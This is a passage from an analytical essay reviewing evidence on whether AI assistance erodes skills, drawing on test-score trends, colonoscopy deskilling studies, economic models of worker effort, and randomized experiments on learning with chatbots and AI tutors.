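Differences between places are a bigger problem for the phone explanation. Teenagers in Japan, Britain and Norway all have smartphones, yet reading scores fell about eight times as fast in Norway as in the other two. Wyckoff finds similar variation within the United States, where the weakest eighth-graders' math scores fell a lot in 14 states and rose modestly in six. Chalkbeat points out in *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* (2026) that scores also fell in early grades, where few children use social media. A supporter of the phone explanation could reply that young children use other screens more than they used to, or that some schools and parents limit the harm. These replies are reasonable, but supporting them requires data on how children in each place use their devices.

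The five explanations are compatible, and there are others. Wyckoff cites evidence that school budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis explain about a quarter of the fall in eighth-grade mathematics scores between 2009 and 2019. Kane himself told Chalkbeat that researchers have no definitive answer. Premise 1's claim that reading scores have declined in many countries is well supported, but the evidence that social media caused a material part of the decline is circumstantial.

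There is even less evidence about older automation, since none of these tests measures how much people rely on spellcheckers, calculators or translation software. According to Rogelberg, Maine gave laptops to its seventh-graders and saw no improvement in test scores over 15 years, but this does not show that scores declined.

### Signs of recovery

Some American states are a partial exception to premise 4, that nothing corrects the decline in time. Mississippi passed a law in 2013 that changed how schools taught reading, with more attention to how letters represent sounds. Its fourth-graders improved in reading between 2013 and 2019 while the national average fell. Seven states and Washington, D.C., improved in reading between 2022 and 2025, and all of them had adopted comprehensive reforms of this kind. None of the ten states that had avoided such reforms improved.

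That does not prove the reforms worked. Florida and Arizona had adopted many of the same measures but did not improve, and Chalkbeat reports that Kane found no strong correlation between the number of measures a state adopted and its gains. The recovery does show that falling scores can rise again while people keep using smartphones.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Generative AI can't have started these declines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly a decade after American test scores began to fall. Students took the 2022 PISA test before the release. Interviews for the latest adult survey also began before it and ended in 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long.

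AI could have contributed to the fall in reading scores in the newest PISA results. Average scores in OECD countries fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025, which was half of the decade's total decline. By 2025, 46% of students in those countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families but by only 4 among disadvantaged students. If advantaged students had let AI do more of their reading, that could explain the difference, but the averages can't show whether they did. American students had access to the same chatbots, yet their state tests showed the first signs of a recovery in reading in 2025.

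## Whether professionals lose skills when AI assists them

Premise 2 also applies to people who were good at their work before AI arrived, and national test scores don't measure whether they keep their skills. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments in which AI left learners worse off, but say it is unclear whether the harm extends to skills people already have. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds abnormal growths.

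### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and mark possible polyps.

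Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared the diagnostic colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before installation with those they did in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

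The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI, which may be why Chalkidis and Søgaard described this study as randomised. Once installed, the system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so days with AI can be fairly compared with days without it in the same months. The before-and-after comparison is less secure because it covers different periods, and other things may have changed between them.

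### What else could explain the fall

The patients and the workload both changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from the waiting list. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry might miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. But the doctors had stopped doing screening examinations, so they may not have been busier overall.

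People from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment covered both differences, though it used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or older. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

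The fall also varied widely between doctors and centres. Among the five female doctors, the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell by 8 and 12 points, and the other two by about 1 and 4. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls may be due to regression to the mean. A centre that did unusually well in the autumn, partly by luck, will probably do worse in the winter anyway. This can explain why those with the highest rates fell most, but it can explain the average fall only if the group as a whole had a lucky autumn. Several years of earlier results would help to show whether swings of six points are normal.

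The results with AI switched on are hard to explain by lost skill alone. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. Lost skill could explain the drop if the AI did not fully make up for it, but so could a change in patients or workload, which would have lowered the rate whether or not AI was on.

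Margondai and colleagues report the objection that other measures did not fall significantly, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

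van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps may put more attention into exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve enough unaided skill, for example by scheduling regular work with the AI off. It is a sensible idea, but if the Polish doctors had made a good trade, they should have done better with AI than they used to do without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as one that generates a hypothesis and does not settle it.

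### Doctors in Norway and California

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they did 5,013 procedures between 2021 and 2025. The study measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than adenoma detection because it doesn't need a laboratory.

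| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three finished higher than they started and three finished lower.

The study had no group that never used AI, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors are a better test of this, but there were only six. The doctors also judged polyp size themselves.

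*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, treats a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, unaided detection in that study held steady after AI was introduced. They add that the result is hard to interpret because doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons.

*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, looked only at how well doctors performed with AI. In a three-month trial at Stanford, one outpatient unit received the AI and five others did not. This trial was not randomised either. The researchers compared the change at the AI unit with the change at the other units over the same months. The 24 doctors at the AI unit found adenomas in 41.8% of patients before the AI arrived and in 40.1% with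 it. The comparison with the other units also showed no detectable benefit.

This was surprising, because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may have inspected the bowel more carefully because they knew what the researchers were testing. They worry that doctors at Stanford may have unconsciously examined the bowel less thoroughly because they trusted the AI to catch anything they missed, even though it can only mark polyps that appear on the screen. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, which did randomise patients, also found almost no difference among experienced doctors, whose detection rates were 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without.

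### Whether the three studies fit together

The Polish and Norwegian studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The Norwegian study included so few doctors that it could have missed a real loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A four-point fall would be within both studies' margins of error, although they measured slightly different things.

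Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI might therefore make doctors less careful while they are used to having it, and the effect might fade once they stop. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, so he is partly reinterpreting his own earlier result.

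The Stanford result also fits this account. If doctors look less carefully when AI is on, that could cancel out its help, and the habit could carry over to days when it is off. But all three results also fit another explanation, that AI makes little difference to experienced doctors and the Polish fall came from the patients, the workload or chance. Experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

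On this evidence, doctors look unlikely to lose skills lastingly after a few months of using AI. They could plausibly become less careful for a while, which would also harm patients, because a missed adenoma can become cancer whether the doctor was unable to see it or didn't look carefully enough.

### Lost skill and withdrawn effort

People can do worse without a tool because they have lost a skill, or because they have stopped trying as hard. Suppose the Portuguese translator's score without AI drops from 80 to 72 after a year of working with it. If she scores 80 again as soon as someone offers her a large bonus, she never lost the skill. If the bonus makes no difference but a month of practice brings her score back up, she probably had lost it.

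The Polish doctors' performance fell so quickly that it suggests they were making less effort rather than losing skill. They had decades of experience and were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, so they had little chance to forget how. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) explains that people keep a skill better if they have practised it well beyond the point of first mastering it, as these doctors had. Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but they suspect that AI left doctors less motivated, focused and responsible, which is a change in effort. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

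*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports other researchers' experiments on this question. When AI advice appeared automatically, people suspended judgement on 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI. Paying people for accuracy made them suspend judgement more often and answer more accurately, and the experimenters concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". However, paid people with AI still fell far short of those without it. The experimenters had also chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the results may not apply to a tool that is usually right.

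Reduced effort can still lead to lost skill. *The Capability Transfer* points out that deferring to advice that is usually right makes sense each time, but removes the practice that builds expertise. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) uses a meta-analysis of 53 studies to estimate how fast unused skills fade, and finds that mental skills fade about twice as fast as physical ones. That fits what Casner found in pilots. But these rates come from research on skills people had stopped using, and most professionals with AI still do part of the work themselves.

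The two explanations predict different results:

| | Withdrawn effort | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| When performance falls | As soon as people expect help | Gradually, through lack of practice |
| When a reward makes people try harder | It recovers at once | It recovers little |
| How people inspect the bowel | Quickly or less thoroughly | Thoroughly, but they miss polyps in plain view |
| What restores performance | Motivation, or losing the tool | Practice |

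To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year. Before and after that year, all the doctors would look for adenomas in the same recorded colonoscopies without AI, so a change in patients could not affect the result. In the final test, some doctors, chosen at random, would be paid for each correct answer. If the doctors who had used AI did worse than the others only when unpaid, they were making less effort. They had probably lost skill if they did worse even when paid, and another test after a month of unaided work would show how much they had regained.

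Recorded videos can't test how well a doctor moves the camera, so researchers would also need to track real procedures. They would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more than that because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

### Accountants, programmers and worried doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

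It is only an early signal, according to the review. Outside medicine, the clearest case of a lasting loss involves older software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants' employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is much more likely to cause forgetting than three months of partial help, but a single group of accountants can't show how common such losses are.

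In 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks, which created an accidental experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two business days. A later version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), compared more than 36,000 users in Italy and other European countries. It found that experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code.

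This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so programmers had little time to lose skills. The slowdown among experienced ones is better explained by the loss of a useful tool. Italians also increased their use of software that bypasses such blocks, so some of them probably never lost access. The improvement among less experienced programmers is the opposite of what dependence would predict, at least that early. On software development since then, Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and self-reports, neither of which can show that AI caused a loss of skill.

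In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is a similar survey about lung procedures. These surveys are evidence only of worry. Reports of no worry wouldn't show that skills were intact either, because professionals may not notice how far their skills have slipped, or may play it down, as *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* warns.

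### Why an employer might let skills fade

An employer could notice that its staff are losing skills and still decide not to prevent it. "Use it or Slowly Lose it", a working paper by James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor, models this mathematically. Shumsky and Taylor explain the work in the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. In the model, workers can check the AI's output or pass it along unchecked. Checking takes effort, and the employer bears most of the cost of a mistake, so it has to pay workers to stay alert.

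Workers' failure to check an AI's output is the biggest problem when the AI is fairly reliable but not perfect. Workers check a bad tool because they expect errors, and a perfect tool doesn't need checking. Between these extremes, a better AI can reduce the employer's profits, because workers are more tempted to stop checking and the employer has to pay more to prevent it. Workers who stop checking gradually lose the skill to check. Making lost skills easier to relearn can backfire, because workers who think they can catch up later are less careful now.

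Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show with a related model how effort can disappear without any change in output. In its simplest form, a worker chooses effort *e* to maximise

$$p(e + s + a) - \gamma e$$

where *s* is skill, *a* is help from AI, *p* is the value of the output and *γ* is the cost of a unit of effort. Extra input brings smaller and smaller gains, so the worker stops once the total reaches a certain level. Say that level is 10. A worker with a skill of 6 and no AI puts in 4 units of effort. If AI then supplies 3 units, she puts in 1. Her output is the same, and she has taken the whole benefit as easier work.

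Aouad and colleagues then let skill depend on past effort, so easier work leads to weaker skills. In this simple version, however, losing skill also slows further loss. If the worker's skill drops to 4, she has to put in 3 units of effort to reach 10, and the extra effort helps maintain her remaining skill. This effect can fail if the AI is unreliable and skilled people are better at judging its output. Skilled workers may then put in more effort than unskilled ones, and the workforce can split into a group that stays skilled and a group that doesn't.

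Both models assume that skills fade with less effort, so they are not evidence that professionals are losing skills. But they give a reason to doubt that employers will always step in, especially if other people bear the consequences of mistakes, as the translator's readers do. Taylor advises managers to check the finished work and also test whether their staff can still spot errors.

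## Whether people still learn when AI helps them

Premise 2, that AI weakens skill, also covers people who never had the skill. An experienced doctor who stops practising still has decades of habit to fall back on, but a pupil who lets a chatbot do the practice may never learn the skill at all, a problem called never-skilling. Learners are easier to study than professionals because researchers can assign them to groups at random and give them all the same test. These experiments have found both large losses and clear gains.

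### Why easy practice can teach less

In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down during practice but help them remember more later, such as spreading study over several days or recalling a fact instead of looking it up. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). In a second experiment, students who had only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it.

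When AI supplies answers on demand, it removes this kind of difficulty. Suppose a trainee translator meets a Portuguese idiom she half knows. Without AI, she tries to remember what it means, guesses from the context and learns from her teacher that she was wrong. With a chatbot, she reads the correct English straight away. She sees the right answer either way, but with the chatbot she doesn't practise recalling it or find out what she didn't know.

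Not every difficulty is desirable, though. Beginners who don't know how to start a problem learn little by staring at it, and they often learn more from studying a worked solution than from trying to find their own. A chatbot's answer could therefore help someone who is stuck but hold back someone who would have solved the problem alone.

### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

The best-known experiment on learning with AI took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without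 help.

One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT-4 through an interface much like ChatGPT's. A third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written by teachers without giving the answer.

In practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, or about 50 marks for every 60 the textbook group earned. The guided-tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

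A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the plain chatbot far better than the textbook. The guided tutor's result is also less impressive than it first looks, because pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

The guided tutor also had the correct solutions in its instructions, whereas the plain chatbot got only about half of the problems right. Some pupils who used the plain chatbot may therefore have learned its mistakes (mis-skilling) as well as skipped the work. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so this harm has probably shrunk, but reliable answers give pupils even less reason to think for themselves.

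### Taking the tool away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three trials with 1,222 American adults. Two used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college entrance exam. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution to each problem, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

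| Trial | People analysed | Correct: had AI | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions trial fixed the first one's screening flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar that vanished when the AI did, so both groups had to adjust to a changed screen. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises all three trials with an effect of about −0.42 standard deviations, but that figure comes from the reading trial alone. The second fractions trial, the better of the two, found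 −0.20.

Participants were paid whether or not their answers were correct, so some may have known how to solve the last problems and not bothered. The paper's explanations are also mostly about effort. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long, and people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do. If that is right, the danger is that learners get into the habit of giving up and so practice less.

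Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order by following five clues. The 124 participants included in the analysis first solved puzzles alone. For the next 20 minutes, some could reveal the position of one object in exchange for points, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in another. A solved puzzle earned one point. Then everyone worked alone again.

All three groups got faster between the first and last rounds. People who never had the AI gained 1.95 correct placements per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This pattern is consistent with easy help slowing learning without destroying existing skill. The evidence is thin, however, because the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate in the last round. The cheap-help group did take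 longer, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had no AI.

### Programmers and consultants learning something new

Workers also learn on the job, where they have deadlines. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

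The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, suggests that people working by hand learned to fix errors because they made more of them, an example of a desirable difficulty. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's code, so the result bears on premise 3 as well.

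A junior programmer's boss might accept a lower quiz score in return for faster work, but in this experiment AI help saved little time. The trade-off could be better on a routine task.

Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a larger trial by Emma Wiles and colleagues, in which almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science tasks that were new to them. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that consultants with AI did better on the tasks, but were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at recognising what the AI could not do, and were more confident in the AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard give no scores, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. The combination is still worrying for premise 3, because a person who overrates a tool is less likely to check it.

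### Learners who did better with AI

Ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a short essay about it. They chose at random which students could use AI, then tested all of them without it.

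Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 63.5% on average, and the others scored 56.3%. On a new test a week later, the AI group's lead had narrowed from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9. These gains are modest, since the first test had five questions and the lead on it amounted to about a third of a question. But the effect was in the opposite direction from the one in Turkey, and the students used standard ChatGPT with no special instructions.

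The AI group spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which may be why it learned more. But everyone had the same 35 minutes in a supervised room, so the time saved on writing went mostly into studying. The result may not hold for students at home, who could spend that time on something else.

AI tutors built for a particular course have done well in short trials. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in a well-run class with group problem-solving and one through an AI tutor designed for the course. They randomised the order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test straight afterwards. The class was a demanding comparison because it used methods that usually beat lectures. But a tutor that experts have written for one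 lesson is very different from a general chatbot.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools that compared human tutors with an AI model trained for teaching. The 165 pupils did at least as well with the AI on every measure of learning. Human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before sending it, but changed almost nothing in 76.4% of them. The trial shows that the AI could write good tutoring messages. However, the platform presented the tutor to pupils as a person, and they might make less effort for a tutor they know is a machine.

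The strongest workplace evidence comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 agents at a software company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that when that system went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. If they had become dependent on it, they should have slowed to their old pace or below.

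The system's design may explain this. It drew on the best agents' conversations at the company, so each suggestion was a small worked example, and the agent saw at once how the customer reacted. However, speed is only part of the skill, and an agent can memorise good phrases without getting better at diagnosing an unusual fault.

What people learn from an AI tool can also depend on how experienced they are. Yao describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which some patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant outperformed the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think the AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others.

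### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial of AI tutoring in ordinary schools, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor asks guiding questions and is set up not to give answers. Other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software without an AI tutor.

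Assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part for the whole of the second year. Sal Khan, who founded the platform, prefers the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* (Khan, 2026).

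Either gain is good value at $15 per pupil per year. But both are close to what earlier research predicts from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI, and the records of what pupils typed suggest this is because they made little use of the AI. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical pupil used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages like "idk".

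Within the programme, pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but the number of chats made no difference once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for mastery. The trial is therefore reassuring about adding a guided tutor to supervised practice, but it provides little evidence about heavy AI use, because there was hardly any.

### Answers, hints and the price of asking

Across these experiments, people who asked for explanations usually learned more than people who asked for answers. In the second fractions trial, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them submitted better essays, but that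 advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without it.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people chose how to use the AI. In the fractions trial, participants who had the AI but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Both groups had worked through the problems by themselves, so the 12-point gap must largely reflect what kind of person ignores an available answer. The groups had shown no such difference on the three easy questions at the start.

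The groups in the engineers' results were also very small. The highest average, 86%, came from people who generated code first and then asked questions about it, but only two people did that, too few to justify choosing it as a study method.

The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence on this point because pupils were randomly assigned to the plain chatbot or the guided one, although the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Still, the same difference between getting answers and getting explanations appears in school mathematics, programming and college study, and it fits what psychologists knew about practice before chatbots existed. The difference is probably real, though smaller than comparisons between volunteers suggest.

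What people do before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. Wu and colleagues measured the share of time each person spent reasoning before asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute session was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. These people also chose how long to think, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement. But the finding fits the idea of desirable difficulties, since a learner who has tried and failed knows what to look for in the solution.

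Charging more for help is one way to make people think first. In the puzzle experiment, people with cheap help asked for it an average of 6.67 times and those with expensive help 3.33 times, though chance could plausibly account for that difference. A delay could serve the same purpose, as could a rule that pupils must submit an attempt before the tutor replies.

People also seem to use AI differently depending on what they stand to gain. In the second fractions trial, 61% of participants with AI used it mainly for answers. At Middlebury, the same share of AI users worked with it instead of having it write for them. The Middlebury students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on how they did, whereas the people solving fractions got the same fee whatever they answered. The groups also differed in other ways, and knowing about a test does not always keep people from relying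 heavily on AI. Shen and Tamkin's engineers expected a quiz but were told to work as quickly as possible, and half of the 24 whose habits the researchers classified relied heavily on the AI.

### Study modes and critical AI feedback

The obvious remedy is to build AI that works more like the guided tutor, and several companies already offer this as an option. ChatGPT has a Study Mode that asks questions and works through a problem in steps, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a Learning mode that leaves some of the work to the user.

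Chalkidis and Søgaard would go further and change how ordinary assistants behave. Under what they call "critical AI feedback", an assistant would sometimes ask users to supply a step, check a fact or clarify their request, instead of giving a long answer at once. The simplest version would instruct the model to balance helpfulness against protecting the user's cognitive abilities. A more thorough version would reward the model for doing this during training.

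They tried the instruction on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with a few everyday requests. When asked for a recipe, it responded with questions about the user's tastes and ingredients. They have not tested whether this helps anyone learn, and say that someone should. The recipe example shows why a test is necessary, because a question protects a skill only if answering it exercises that skill. A cook who says what is in her fridge will get a more suitable recipe, but she hasn't practised deciding what to do with the ingredients.

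Even a well-designed tutor can give away answers. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* describes how part of the system behind Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, used to work out all the remaining steps of a problem behind the scenes. When engineers limited it to the steps the pupil had already done, Khanmigo gave the answer away half as often. This is a useful improvement, but Khan Academy measured the tutor's behaviour, not what pupils learned.

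The harder problem is that people may not want such tools. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils in Tennessee tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answer, even in a supervised lesson where no ordinary chatbot was provided. At home, a pupil who finds Study Mode annoying can switch it off. Companies have little reason to stop her, since Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that a more demanding assistant may seem like a step backwards commercially.

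Making the tutor more prominent may not get pupils to use it more. In January 2026 Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically when an exercise loaded. Pupils in the remedial sessions still averaged about 2.6 chats a week that spring, the same as the previous autumn, although they were practising for longer. Oreopoulos and colleagues also ran an experiment in one class that required some pupils to consult an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

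A chess training study gives some support for not letting learners decide when AI helps them. Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues (2025) trained players for 12 weeks with an AI that offered tips at key moments. Some players could also ask for tips whenever they liked, and those players improved less.

Schools can also leave the tools alone and change what students need them for. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested in 2026 that courses could allow unrestricted AI on assignments if the main assessment forbids it. Students would then have a reason to ask AI for explanations rather than answers. This depends on students connecting their homework to the assessment early enough, and a 13-year-old may not change how he does his homework in October because of an exam in June.

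### From minutes to years

The argument about cultural decline concerns years of AI use, and most of these experiments lasted less than an hour.

| Experiment | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 10 to 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | After a short break |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
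| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four practice sessions | In the same session |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | At the end of each term |

A loss measured in one sitting could fade. The Turkish pupils who learned less could catch up when a teacher returned to the topic or when they revised for their finals. The loss could also grow, especially in mathematics, where a pupil who never mastered fractions will struggle with algebra and have more reason to ask the chatbot next time. A short experiment can't show which will happen. Research on desirable difficulties gives another reason to distrust immediate tests in particular, since in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment the method that proved better later looked worse after five minutes.

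The few longer-term results are mixed. André Barcaui (2025) had 120 undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test about six weeks later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. Unlike Contractor and Reyes's result, this suggests that a loss can last for weeks. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer periods of AI use. That is weak evidence against steadily growing harm, because studies of different lengths also differ in their students, subjects and tests.

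According to a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka that Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But the players used the computer as an opponent, so they still had to find their own moves, and they could not use it in tournaments.

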